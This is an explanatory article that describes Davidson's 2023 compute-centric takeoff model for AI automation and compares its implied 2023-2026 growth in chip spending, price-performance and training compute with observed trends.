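# The 2023 compute-centric takeoff model checked against AI developments from 2023 to 2026

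## What did the 2023 model claim, and how does it work?

The Full Takeoff Model is a computer simulation of how investment in artificial intelligence, research progress and automation reinforce one another. Tom Davidson developed it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of the mental work people are paid for to being able to do all of it. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives a median estimate of about three years. Writers on AI often call this period "takeoff", but some use that word for the later progress from human-level to superhuman AI, so "automation span" is a less ambiguous name.

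The model extends an earlier forecast, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report. Cotra used comparisons with biological systems and trends in machine learning to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could do human work, and then projected when someone could afford that much. Davidson kept this approach but made two large changes. Spending and research speed up as AI becomes valuable, and AI systems well short of full human ability already do some of the research. The research institute Epoch AI wrote the code, ran the simulations and presented them in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, along with a "playground" where anyone can change the inputs.

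### Tasks, and what it means to automate them

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes all office work and much manual work. A plumber's cognitive tasks include seeing and hearing the problem, choosing a plan and deciding from second to second what to do next, but not the physical movement.

Some tasks matter more than others, so the model needs weights. In part 1 of the full report, the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020:

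weight of a task = dollars that all workers earn while doing it ÷ dollars that all workers earn

Each worker adds her hours on the task times her hourly pay to the numerator. "20% of cognitive tasks" therefore means tasks that account for 20% of pay, regardless of how many tasks that is. The weights stay fixed at their 2020 values, so a task's weight doesn't shrink when automation makes it cheaper, but work invented later isn't counted.

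AI can "readily perform" a task if organisations would profit from the necessary engineering and workflow changes, and could finish them within a year if they made this a priority. It can "readily automate" the task only if there are also enough chips to do it at scale. For example, if people write a billion emails a day, there must be enough chips for AI to write more than a billion equally useful emails a day. The automation span is the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%.

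Davidson calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary. A one-off success such as self-driving cars might push AI past 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. The 20% is worth about $10 trillion a year, since world output is roughly $100 trillion and about half of that pays for labour.

The model defines both end points by what AI could readily automate, whether or not anyone uses it that way. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that AI would take about ten years to spread from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks in practice, compared with about three years for the capability, provided that developers manage to make it safe. Davidson concedes that nobody has a straightforward way to measure the share of tasks AI could readily automate, so anyone checking the model has to use proxies.

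### Effective compute

The model measures progress in AI with a single quantity, the effective compute in the largest training run. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to build a system. Effective compute adjusts this number for the quality of the algorithms:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

"Software" means how much more each operation achieves than it did with 2020 algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the arithmetic, software has doubled, which has the same effect as buying twice as many chips. "FLOP per dollar" is the price-performance of the chips. Davidson splits the last factor again, into the world's total spending on AI computation and the fraction of that computation used for one training run. The split matters because developers can raise the fraction very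 quickly, but only until a single run reaches about its realistic maximum share of the world's chips, which he puts at around 10%.

The three factors multiply, so their continuous growth rates add. In the full report's worked example, spending grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and software at 40%. Effective compute then grows at 110% a year, which is a little under half an order of magnitude (OOM, a factor of ten) annually, and a millionfold increase takes about 13 years.

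Davidson makes the strong assumption that, with the ideas of 2020, some amount of compute would have been enough to train AI capable of every cognitive task, and that better algorithms only reduce the amount needed. The framework doesn't account for the possibility that progress requires a new kind of system altogether. His median estimate of the compute needed with 2020 algorithms is 1e36 FLOP, which is ten times Cotra's median for a somewhat weaker kind of AI. The largest training run he knew of had used about 3e24 FLOP, some 300 billion times less. Epoch AI's results page, *Monte Carlo analysis*, gives the same 1e36 but in terms of 2022 algorithms. At the slow pace of software progress that Davidson assumed, the two-year difference changes the requirement by less than a factor of two, but at a faster pace the change would be larger.

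### The gap between 20% and 100%

Davidson defines the effective FLOP gap as the ratio of the effective compute needed to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks to that needed for AI that can readily perform 20% of them. His best guess is 10,000, or 4 OOMs, and he finds anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. Among the model's inputs, only the training requirement has more influence on the length of the span, but the evidence for the size of the gap is weak.

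Part of the estimate comes from comparing AI systems of different sizes. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 2.5 OOMs more effective compute to train than its predecessor GPT-2, and people who used both could judge the difference. Davidson guessed that AI able to do 20% of language work would need two more jumps of that size, or 5 OOMs, to do all of it. Benchmark scores gave him a similar figure. In a projection by Lukas Finnveden, language models pass 90% on the easiest benchmark about 4 OOMs before they pass it on the hardest. Davidson cut this to 3 because newer training recipes get more out of each operation. He then added 2 because paid work varies far more than language benchmarks do, which brought the total to about 5, but the size of that addition is a guess.

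Evidence from human brains suggests a much narrower gap. Studies of people associate a 10% larger brain with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase in brain size is about 24 successive 10% increases, or roughly 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. A model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute, which puts the gap at 2 OOMs, and more aggressive assumptions reduce it to half an OOM. This extrapolates far beyond the range of human brain sizes. It also treats ability as a single scale. Davidson's own counterexample is the calculator, which multiplies seven-digit numbers that a person with an IQ of 45 could not. AI with similarly uneven abilities can take over some tasks long before others, which widens the gap.

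Task horizon is another reason to expect a wide gap. The horizon is the amount of work a model must do before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. If training on ten-second tasks is enough for a fifth of cognitive work but the rest requires training on month-long tasks, the longer horizon alone raises the training compute needed by about 5 OOMs.

Messy workplaces have the opposite effect. In a toy example from the full report, there are 100 elementary tasks, each job uses 90 of them, and AI becomes useful in a job only when it can do 80 of that job's 90. Very little is automated until AI can do most of the 100 tasks, and then nearly every job becomes automatable at about the same time. Davidson's definition of "readily" strengthens this argument because it allows firms only a year to reorganise.

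He graded each line of evidence by how much weight he gave it, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Gap it suggests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement for full automation | An upper limit | 5 |
| Differences in compute needs between domains | About 5 OOMs; 8 plausible | 4 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |
| Gains from compute within one domain | About 5 OOMs | 3 |
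| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 3 OOMs; 0.5 plausible | 3 |
| Limits of AI at the time | A high starting point | 3 |
| Animal brain size | About 3 OOMs; 1 plausible | 2 |
| Task horizon | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |

The 4-OOM gap is a compromise between estimates that disagree by several orders of magnitude (OOMs). It also depends on how much compute full automation requires. If it required only 1e30 FLOP, Davidson would guess a gap of 2 to 3 OOMs, because there would be little room below that requirement. At 1e38 FLOP or more, he would guess 5 to 6.

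### One step of the simulation

The program runs in short time steps. At each step, it does the multiplication above to get the effective compute in the largest training run, then looks up the share of tasks that AI trained with that much compute can do. Davidson's best guesses set two points, 1e32 FLOP for 20% of tasks and 1e36 FLOP for 100%, and the code calculates the others with a formula.

| Share of cognitive tasks | Effective compute needed, in FLOP |
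|---|---|
| Just above 0% | 1e30 |
| 5% | 4e30 |
| 10% | 1.4e31 |
| 20% | 1e32 |
| 50% | 5e33 |
| 100% | 1e36 |

The model then checks whether there are enough chips to run AI in place of the people it would replace. There usually are, because training a system takes vastly more compute than running one copy of it. On Davidson's best guesses, the world could run about ten trillion copies of a fully capable AI by the time someone had trained the first. Spare chips also let a smaller AI match a larger one by thinking for longer, up to a limit. Including this effect alone brings full automation forward by about five years.

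Automation then raises output. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people move to the other half, where twice as many of them now work on each task, and output at least doubles. AI can also do far more of its own half than people did, which raises output by up to another factor of four. The gain is capped because the tasks that still need people limit total output. Output therefore rises two- to eightfold, depending on how many copies of the AI are running. The method comes from growth economics, and the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* cites the work of Aghion, Jones and Jones as a source.

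Davidson applies the same reasoning to software and chip research to calculate the research uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up AI research. In the model, AI automates research tasks somewhat earlier than tasks in the wider economy, but it can never replace some inputs. Chip research needs physical equipment, and software research needs computing power for experiments, so even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could speed up research only up to a limit.

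Davidson used past data to estimate how much extra research improves software and chips. Each doubling of cumulative research spending has gone with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar for chips and about 1.25 doublings of efficiency for software. Each further doubling takes more spending than the one before, so progress slows unless research effort keeps growing. Higher GDP also means more money for chips, even if AI's share of spending stays constant. When GDP growth rises from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest training run grows four percentage points faster. All of these gains enter the multiplication at the start of the next step.

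When AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, which takes about 5e30 FLOP on the schedule above, the program switches human spending on chips, research and training runs to a faster growth rate. Davidson calls this "wake-up". In reality, investors and governments would change their minds gradually, and Davidson describes his own investment assumptions as hacky.

### Where the three years come from

In a toy version of the model, where nobody puts AI to work on anything, crossing the four-OOM gap takes about eight years. Effective compute grows at first by about 0.7 OOMs a year because developers devote a rising fraction of the world's chips to the largest run. That fraction soon reaches its limit, after contributing about one of the four OOMs. The other three come from growth of about 0.4 OOMs a year. A gap of 2 OOMs would take only two or three years to cross, because the rising fraction would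 contribute half of it.

Without AI automation, the full model gives about 12 years, because it adds frictions that the toy version leaves out. For example, new chip designs take time to reach factories, and doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress. Once AI starts doing research and adding to GDP, the 12 years fall to about 5. AI's contribution to its own improvement shortens the span by a factor of about 2.5, the largest single effect in the sequence.

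The model gives those 5 years when every input takes its best-guess value. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random between a conservative and an aggressive value. The median result was 2.9 years, which is the source of the headline. It is lower than 5 partly because the procedure redraws any combination of inputs which implies that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research. Low training requirements with a wide gap imply this, so the redrawing removes many of the wide gaps, which lowers the median gap to 3.3 OOMs and shortens the span to about 4 years. The median falls by about another year because some simulations make AI research much easier to automate than other work. The redrawing rests on a judgement about what AI could do when Davidson wrote, and later developments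 can make that judgement outdated.

The results vary widely around the median, as the table of percentiles shows (in years). They include only the 89% of simulations in which full automation arrives by 2100.

| Percentile | Simulation, whole economy | Simulation, AI research | Davidson's own view, whole economy | Davidson's own view, AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
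| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 | 25 |

Davidson's summary text rounds differently and puts the 90th percentile for the whole economy at 11 years, while his tables have 12.5. Spans of under a year come mostly from simulations with a small gap and ample room to raise the fraction of chips used in one training run, or from those where AI has already automated much of AI research before the span begins. The span is also shorter when full automation requires less training compute. When Davidson reran the analysis with a median training requirement of about 1e31 FLOP instead of 1e36, the median span fell to 1.7 years.

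The median takeoff lasts three years, but about 74% of the simulations count as slow under a definition proposed earlier by Paul Christiano, another researcher. He suggested calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

### A separate clock for AI research

The second column of the table gives the time AI takes to go from 20% to 100% of the cognitive tasks in software and hardware research. The median is 4.3 years, which is longer than for the economy as a whole, even though Davidson expects research to be easier to automate. The research period is longer because it starts earlier. AI reaches 20% of research tasks while it is still well short of 20% of all paid work, when it can give its developers less help. By the time AI reaches 20% of all paid work, it may already do 40% or more of research tasks, so progress is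 faster from the start of that period.

Davidson expects AI to automate research before the rest of the economy because data on writing code is plentiful, the work seldom involves handling physical objects, and researchers know their own tasks better than anyone else's and face fewer barriers to using AI on them. The gap between the two medians reflects how large he thinks this head start is. Because of this gap, evidence about AI's growing role in research will bear on the forecast for research years before it can settle anything about the whole economy.

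Davidson made two adjustments to the simulated figures. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a span under one year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in ability that the model cannot produce. He also lengthened the span by about 30% in general, to account for delays in putting AI to work, moving people to new tasks and gathering data. These adjustments nearly cancel at the median. His own medians are 3 years for the whole economy and 5 for AI research, with wider tails on both sides than in the simulations. He described his probabilities as still massively in flux.

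### Why a wider gap brings full automation sooner

In the model, a wider gap in difficulty between the first and last tasks to be automated lengthens the time between automating them, but it also makes full automation arrive earlier. This is counterintuitive, since one might expect much harder final tasks to delay full automation.

Davidson tried different values in the model and found that cutting two years from the span between 20% and full automation delayed full automation by three years. This happens because he holds the training requirement for full automation fixed at, say, 1e36 FLOP. If AI that can do 20% of tasks needs 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) less compute than that, it needs 1e32 FLOP. If the gap is 6 OOMs, it needs only 1e30, and the world reaches that point years sooner. Investors then take notice sooner, and AI starts helping with research sooner and keeps helping all the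 way to 1e36. This trade-off holds only for a given training requirement. If full automation turns out to need less compute, it arrives earlier and the span is shorter as well.

Critics have complained about the formula that fills in the schedule of tasks. In the code, the compute needed for 5% or 10% of tasks depends on the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100%. If the hardest tasks turn out to need 1e39 FLOP instead of 1e36, while the requirement for 20% stays at 1e32, the formula cuts the requirement for 5% from about 4e30 to about 3e29, even though nothing about the easy tasks has changed. Wake-up then comes about two and a half years earlier. The formula can be defended on the grounds that tasks bunched closely together above the 20% mark are probably bunched below it too. That is reasonable as a general rule, but it doesn't justify the change when the new information concerns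 only the hardest tasks.

This objection matters less for the trade-off itself. With the requirement for full automation fixed, a wider gap lowers the requirement for 20% whatever formula governs the tasks below that level, so useful AI still comes earlier. A deeper objection is that the same real-world cause may both widen the gap and reduce the help AI gives. If firms find it hard to fit AI into complicated work, for example, the last tasks would be further off, and research would have to wait for people to do the parts AI cannot. Changing the inputs together to represent this (a gap of 7 OOMs, much tighter bottlenecks in research and no benefit from longer thinking) makes full automation later, even though the span is longer. Davidson's result describes changing one input while holding the others fixed, but the causes of a long span in the real world might change several at once.

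The formula also fits poorly with Davidson's own expectations. With his best guesses, it puts only about 2 OOMs between 1% and 20% of tasks. Elsewhere in the full report, he expects that gap to be at least roughly as wide as the gap between 20% and 100%, which he puts at 4 OOMs. With the 20% mark at 1e32 FLOP, his expectation would place the 1% mark near 1e28, about a hundred times lower than in the code, and wake-up would come earlier than in the simulation.

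## What did the model imply for the years 2023 to 2026?

The model's headline dates fall in the 2030s and 2040s, but its simulation starts in 2022. Its growth assumptions therefore imply a path for spending, chips and algorithms from 2023 to 2026 that readers can now compare with events.

That path depends on when wake-up happens, because investment grows faster afterwards. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported in 2023 that Davidson expected wake-up around 2034, which puts all of 2023 to 2026 in the slower period. Alexander thought 2034 was far too late, but he wasn't sure wake-up had already happened, because Davidson had compared it to a war economy, among other things, and AI spending didn't look like that yet. The path is worth working out twice, once assuming wake-up in 2034 and once assuming it came in 2022.

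### The assumed growth rates

Davidson states his rates as continuous growth, in which a quantity growing at rate g multiplies by e^g each year. A quantity growing at 23% doubles in about three years, and one growing at 100% multiplies by about 2.7 in a year.

| Input | Before wake-up | After wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI chips | 22% | 22% |
| Share of the world's AI chips in the largest run | about 55% | 72%, up to a cap |
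| Research effort on chips | 4% | 17% |
| FLOP per dollar, as a result | 20 to 25% | 23% at first, then rising |
| Research labour on software | 20% | 25% |
| Software, as a result | 25 to 28% | 31% |

In the model, world spending on AI chips doubles about every three years. Davidson based this on recent growth in semiconductor revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and how fast countries expanded munitions production in wartime. Much of that evidence comes from industries facing a sudden jump in demand, so it fits the years after wake-up better than the years before. The table uses 22% annual growth for both periods. If spending grew more slowly before wake-up, the model's forecast for 2026 would be lower than the figures below.

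The share of chips in the largest run is the fastest-growing input. When he wrote, Davidson thought developers had room to raise it by 3 to 4 OOMs, and that only 1 to 2 OOMs would remain by 2030. That implies a rise of about 2 OOMs in seven or eight years, or 60 to 65% a year. The playground's default is slightly lower, at 55%.

Davidson gives two figures that don't match for the growth of the share after wake-up. He says it will rise "~3X per year (growth rate of 72%)", but on his own convention a 72% rate is a little more than a doubling each year, and a threefold rise would need 110%. The rest of his arithmetic fits 72%. He has effective compute growing by about 0.7 OOMs a year while the share is rising and 0.4 once it stops. The difference of 0.3 is close to the 0.31 OOMs a year that a 72% rate contributes, while a threefold rise would contribute 0.48. He also allows three years for the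 share to grow tenfold, which is about right for 72% and too long for a threefold rise. "3X" looks like a slip, and for 2023 to 2026 it matters only to someone who thinks wake-up has already happened.

Chips improve slowly at first even after wake-up, because FLOP per dollar depends on cumulative research spending, which responds slowly to changes in annual spending. If annual spending switches from 5% to 17% growth overnight, the cumulative total takes about eight years to reach 10% growth. On these numbers, FLOP per dollar would eventually double every 0.8 years, but it begins by doubling every three. Davidson felt that this was a little slow. He thought annual research spending might more than double in one jump, although he doubted that the field could use the money productively.

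### Why software was the likeliest error

Davidson assumed that the efficiency of software for training highly capable AI was doubling every 2.5 years, and he called this conservative. Most measurements in particular domains showed a doubling every one to two years. He warned that assuming faster doubling would bring full automation forward by two to five years and shorten the span.

He took the slower rate from Ajeya Cotra, whose reasoning is quoted at length in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Her main evidence was a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time for AI able to transform the economy. Researchers can tune their methods directly to a narrow benchmark, but nobody had yet trained such an AI, so gains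 towards it would have to come indirectly. Progress might also require solving several partly separate problems, such as vision and movement. The argument is reasonable, but the size of the adjustment was a judgement, and Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model.

When Davidson estimated in the same article how soon superintelligence would follow full automation, he used a faster rate, writing that software was already doubling roughly once a year. From 2022 to 2026, a yearly doubling gives a 16-fold gain, while a doubling every 2.5 years gives a threefold gain. A reader in 2023 could already have identified the software growth rate as the input most likely to be too low.

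### How fast effective compute should have grown

In the model, effective compute is the product of chip spending, share, FLOP per dollar and software. Before wake-up, their continuous growth rates add up to between 122% and 130% a year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 3.4 to 3.7 a year, or a little over half an order of magnitude.

The playground's default settings give a different total, growth of about 2.5 times a year. Most of the gap seems to come from reading the percentages as ordinary annual increases. Chip spending then grows by a factor of 1.23 a year and the share by 1.55, which combine to 1.9. Software multiplies this by 1.24 to give 2.4, and slow hardware gains bring it to about 2.5. Under Davidson's convention, a 55% rate means growth of 1.73 times a year, so 2.5 is better treated as a low estimate.

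The report's figures of 0.7 and then 0.4 OOMs a year, or 5 times and then 2.5 times, describe the period after wake-up, so neither is the model's forecast for 2023 to 2026. The 0.4 figure matches the playground's 2.5 times a year only by coincidence, since the playground's rate includes a rising share of chips and the 0.4 is what remains once that share stops rising. The post-wake-up rates in the table add up to 0.64 OOMs a year, slightly below the stated 0.7, because FLOP per dollar grows slowly at first and faster later.

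A third figure comes from Astral Codex Ten, which says that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to become 3.6 times better each year, compared with an observed 10.7. The article also uses 3.6 for the observed growth of physical compute alone, so the number may have come from the wrong column. It is still within the range that Davidson's rates imply, and is usable as a high estimate.

The model's dates offer a rough check. The largest training run Davidson knew of used 3e24 FLOP, and wake-up comes at about 5e30. To cover those 6.2 OOMs between 2022 and wake-up in 2034, the largest run would have to grow by 0.52 OOMs a year, or 3.3 times. At 2.5 times a year, it would fall about 1.4 OOMs short in 2034. Davidson thought that longer thinking by a smaller AI might cut the training needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, which could make up the difference. The wake-up date therefore favours the higher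 estimate without excluding the lower one. It counts against the 2023 summary on Astral Codex Ten, in which effective compute grows by about an OOM a year "for a while". If that pace had lasted, wake-up would have come before 2030.

Growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies effective compute by about 39 over four years, which takes the largest run from 3e24 FLOP in 2022 to about 1.2e26 in 2026. At 3.6 times a year, the multiple is about 170 and the run reaches 5e26. If wake-up had already come in 2022, growth of 0.7 OOMs a year would give a multiple of about 630 and a run of 1.9e27.

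In the code, AI automates its first tasks at 1e30 FLOP. Even the fastest of these paths is about 500 times short of that in 2026, and longer thinking could close the gap only with nearly the largest allowance that Davidson considered. His looser expectation was that 1% of tasks would be automatable at around 1e28 FLOP, and the fastest path is about five times short of that. So the model implied that in 2026 AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive work, and probably far less.

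### The dates for 20% and 100%

At the playground's default settings, AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in about 2036 and all of them in about 2040. Davidson's best-guess inputs give full automation in 2044, and his five-year span between the two milestones puts the 20% mark near 2039. The median date for full automation in his 10,000 simulations is 2043. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045, and its median span is 3.6 years, compared with 2.9 in the report. Epoch AI was still developing the model when it released the playground, which may explain some of these differences.

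Davidson's date for full automation is 2038 with a training requirement of 1e33 FLOP and a gap of 3 orders of magnitude, and 2050 with a requirement of 1e39 FLOP and a gap of 6. A requirement a million times larger delays full automation by only twelve years, partly because the wider gap lets useful AI arrive earlier and speed up progress.

The simulations also vary widely around the median. About 1% reach full automation by late 2025, 10% by mid-2029 and 20% by 2032. AI cannot do all cognitive work in 2026, but this rules out only a few per cent of the outcomes Davidson considered, so it is hardly evidence for or against the model.

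### The predictions

The table gives multiples for 2022 to 2026. The low end of each range comes from treating the playground's percentages as ordinary annual increases, and the high end comes from treating them as continuous rates. The rows don't multiply together exactly because of rounding.

| Quantity | Wake-up in 2034 | Wake-up in 2022 | Can anyone check it in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI chips | about 2.5 times | about 2.5 times | Yes, from company accounts |
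| Dollars spent on the largest run | 13 to 22 times | about 43 times | Roughly, from outside estimates |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 to 2.7 times | about 2.5 times | Yes |
| Physical compute in the largest run | 16 to 60 times | about 110 times | Roughly, from outside estimates |
| Software | 2.4 to 3 times | about 3.5 times | Only with wide error bars |
| Effective compute | 39 to 170 times | 370 to 630 times | Only with wide error bars |
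| Tasks AI could readily automate | under 1% | under 1% | Only through proxies |
| Output AI could add | under $500 billion a year | under $500 billion a year | Only through proxies |
| Speed-up of AI research by AI | almost none | almost none | Only through proxies |
| 20% of tasks automatable | 2036 to 2040 | earlier | No |
| 100% of tasks automatable | 2040 to 2045 | earlier | No |

The $500 billion figure comes from Davidson's remark that AI would have to add about that much to world output each year to have automated 1% of tasks. The prediction of almost no research speed-up comes from his formula for automation. If AI automates a fraction x of research tasks, research becomes at least 1/(1−x) times as fast and at most 1/(1−x)³ times as fast. Automating 5% of research tasks would therefore speed up research by between 5% and 17%. On the paths above, AI in 2026 is well short of the compute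 it needs in the model's code to automate more than a few research tasks.

The spending and compute rows are the easiest to test because companies publish their accounts and chip prices are public. The automation rows are harder to test because no statistical office counts the work that firms could hand to AI but haven't.

The span is even harder to check, since the model doesn't have AI reach 20% until the mid-2030s. Even if AI had already passed 20%, nobody could know the length of the span before AI reached 100%. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson offers a substitute that statisticians can measure, the time between world output growing at 5% a year and at 20%, not counting recoveries from wars or disasters. By his count, the five-year average last exceeded 5% in 1974. This measure also starts late, since growth in the median simulation passes 5% between ten and five years before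 full automation. Davidson cautions that economic signs may appear long after AI has gained dangerous abilities.

Evidence from 2023 to 2026 can test the model's predictions of how fast developers add effective compute. The length of the crossing also depends on the size of the effective FLOP gap, and fast growth in these years doesn't guarantee a fast crossing later. If developers quickly raise the share of chips used in the largest run during these years, they reach the 20% mark sooner, but the share is then closer to its cap and has less room to rise and speed up the crossing.

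## Did spending on AI chips and the largest training runs grow as the model assumed?

On the model's path, world spending on AI chips doubles every three years, or grows about 25% a year. Epoch AI has since estimated what buyers paid for 24 types of AI chip in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. The quarterly estimates add up to about $39 billion for 2023, $120 billion for 2024 and $196 billion for 2025, all in 2025 dollars. Spending therefore rose fivefold in two years, compared with about 1.6-fold on the model's path.

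Growth in spending on AI chips has slowed since the first surge, from a tripling in 2024 to a factor of 1.6 in 2025. Sales estimates for 2026 are still incomplete, but the recent pace can be estimated from two other trends. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, and that performance per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests that spending is still growing about 1.7 times a year. This estimate is rough because the two periods don't match exactly, but it is well above 1.25.

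The growth rate in Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy reflects how fast a whole industry can expand. AI chips began as a small part of the semiconductor industry, so their production could probably grow by taking over existing capacity, without waiting for new factories. The bottlenecks of 2025 fit this explanation. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the constraints were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, rather than the supply of processors.

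### Capital spending

The capital spending of large technology companies has also grown much faster than 25% a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025 and, as of a count made after first-quarter earnings, planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, a rise of 77% (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Some of these plans have since grown. In July 2026, Fortune reported that Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its range to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

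Besides AI chips, these totals include buildings, power equipment, networking and ordinary servers, and Amazon's also includes its warehouses. Even if the four companies had bought every AI chip in Epoch AI's count for 2025, chips would have made up less than half of their capital spending. Companies can also cut their spending plans before the year ends. The figures are better evidence of the direction of chip purchases than of their exact growth, but both measures are far ahead of the model.

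### FLOP per dollar

In the model, price-performance grows by between 7% and 28% a year from 2022 to 2026. To measure the actual rate, Epoch AI divided the total peak performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year in constant dollars, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

Performance per dollar grew unevenly. It rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, so the model's faster estimates would have looked too optimistic at the time. Growth then sped up to roughly a doubling a year as most new spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. From the first quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold, or 40% a year. That is somewhat less than the fitted trend, but both rates are above the model's range.

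The longer record also suggests that the model's rate was low. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 from 2016. Over nine years, that is again growth of about 49% a year.

Peak performance overstates what a chip delivers on real work, and prices are uncertain because most of these chips have no list price. Prices in the data also depend on the buyer. Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay roughly the manufacturing cost, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. Google's v6e chip therefore delivers about 2.6 times the average performance per dollar. If developers spent more of their money on chips like this, FLOP per dollar would rise without any improvement in chip technology.

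### The largest training runs

The model's path for physical compute started too low. Davidson took 3e24 FLOP as the size of the largest known training run. OpenAI had released GPT-4 three months before he published but had not disclosed its training compute. Outside estimates put that at about 2e25 FLOP, roughly seven times his figure.

Growth after GPT-4 was also faster than the model assumed. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, used about 5e26 FLOP. That is 25 times as much as GPT-4 used a little over two years earlier, or growth of about four times a year. Training compute for the largest language models has grown slightly faster since 2020, at five times a year (90% confidence interval of four to six). The model implies growth of 2.0 to 2.8 times a year before wake-up and 3.2 times after it. Applying its pre-wake-up growth from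 GPT-4 onward gives a run of 1e26 to 2.2e26 FLOP in mid-2025, so Grok 4 was two to five times larger than the model would have predicted even with the right starting point.

Davidson assumed that growth in training compute would slow, but it continued at about the old rate. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending.

Estimates of the training compute for single models are uncertain because developers rarely publish the figure. For GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, Epoch AI uses a range of 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP. If the estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 were each wrong by a factor of two, in opposite directions, the growth between them could be as low as 2.2 times a year or as high as 7. The low figure would put the largest runs back on the takeoff model's path. The trend across many models makes that unlikely, but these two estimates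 alone can't rule it out.

The evidence for 2026 is only indirect. Grok 4 remains the largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, and the developers of the newest models generally keep their training compute secret. Hardware for a larger run does exist. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit. Chips reach only part of their peak speed in training. At 15% to 35% of peak, the whole site could perform about 2e27 to 4.5e27 FLOP in 100 days, or four to nine times Grok 4's total. This isn't an estimate of any real run, because it assumes the whole site is used and SpaceXAI rents part of its capacity to other companies.

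Costs also rose faster than the model assumed, though older data show a smaller difference. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Their estimate included staff, energy and the price of chips spread over their useful life. The model implies growth of 1.9 to 2.2 times a year before wake-up and about 2.6 after, so by this estimate it was only slightly too low. The current estimate on Epoch AI's dashboard is 3.5 times a year. This fits the other trends, since compute growing five times a year on chips that improve 1.5 times a year requires spending to grow about 3.4 times a year.

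Astral Codex Ten concluded that Davidson and Cotra came pretty close on willingness to spend and on the price of compute. That conclusion was fair for training-run costs as Cottier and colleagues measured them. It no longer holds if those costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and it doesn't hold for total chip spending in any year since 2023.

### The best models were not the largest

A few very large runs set the trend above, and the models that people found most capable often used much less compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Threefold growth in that time is about 1.6 times a year, slower than even the takeoff model's low estimate. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly outperform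 its rivals.

Each full generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. The reason is a change in post-training, the second of two stages of training. In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns from a very large body of text. In post-training, developers refine its behaviour, for instance through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Until late 2024, pre-training typically took about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Researchers then found ways to make extra post-training so productive that a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training.

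In Epoch AI's round-number example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result with $20 million on pre-training and post-training spending unchanged. The tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate that varies by benchmark. The saving also helps explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. That would have required more experiments, data and time, while competitors were already ahead on coding.

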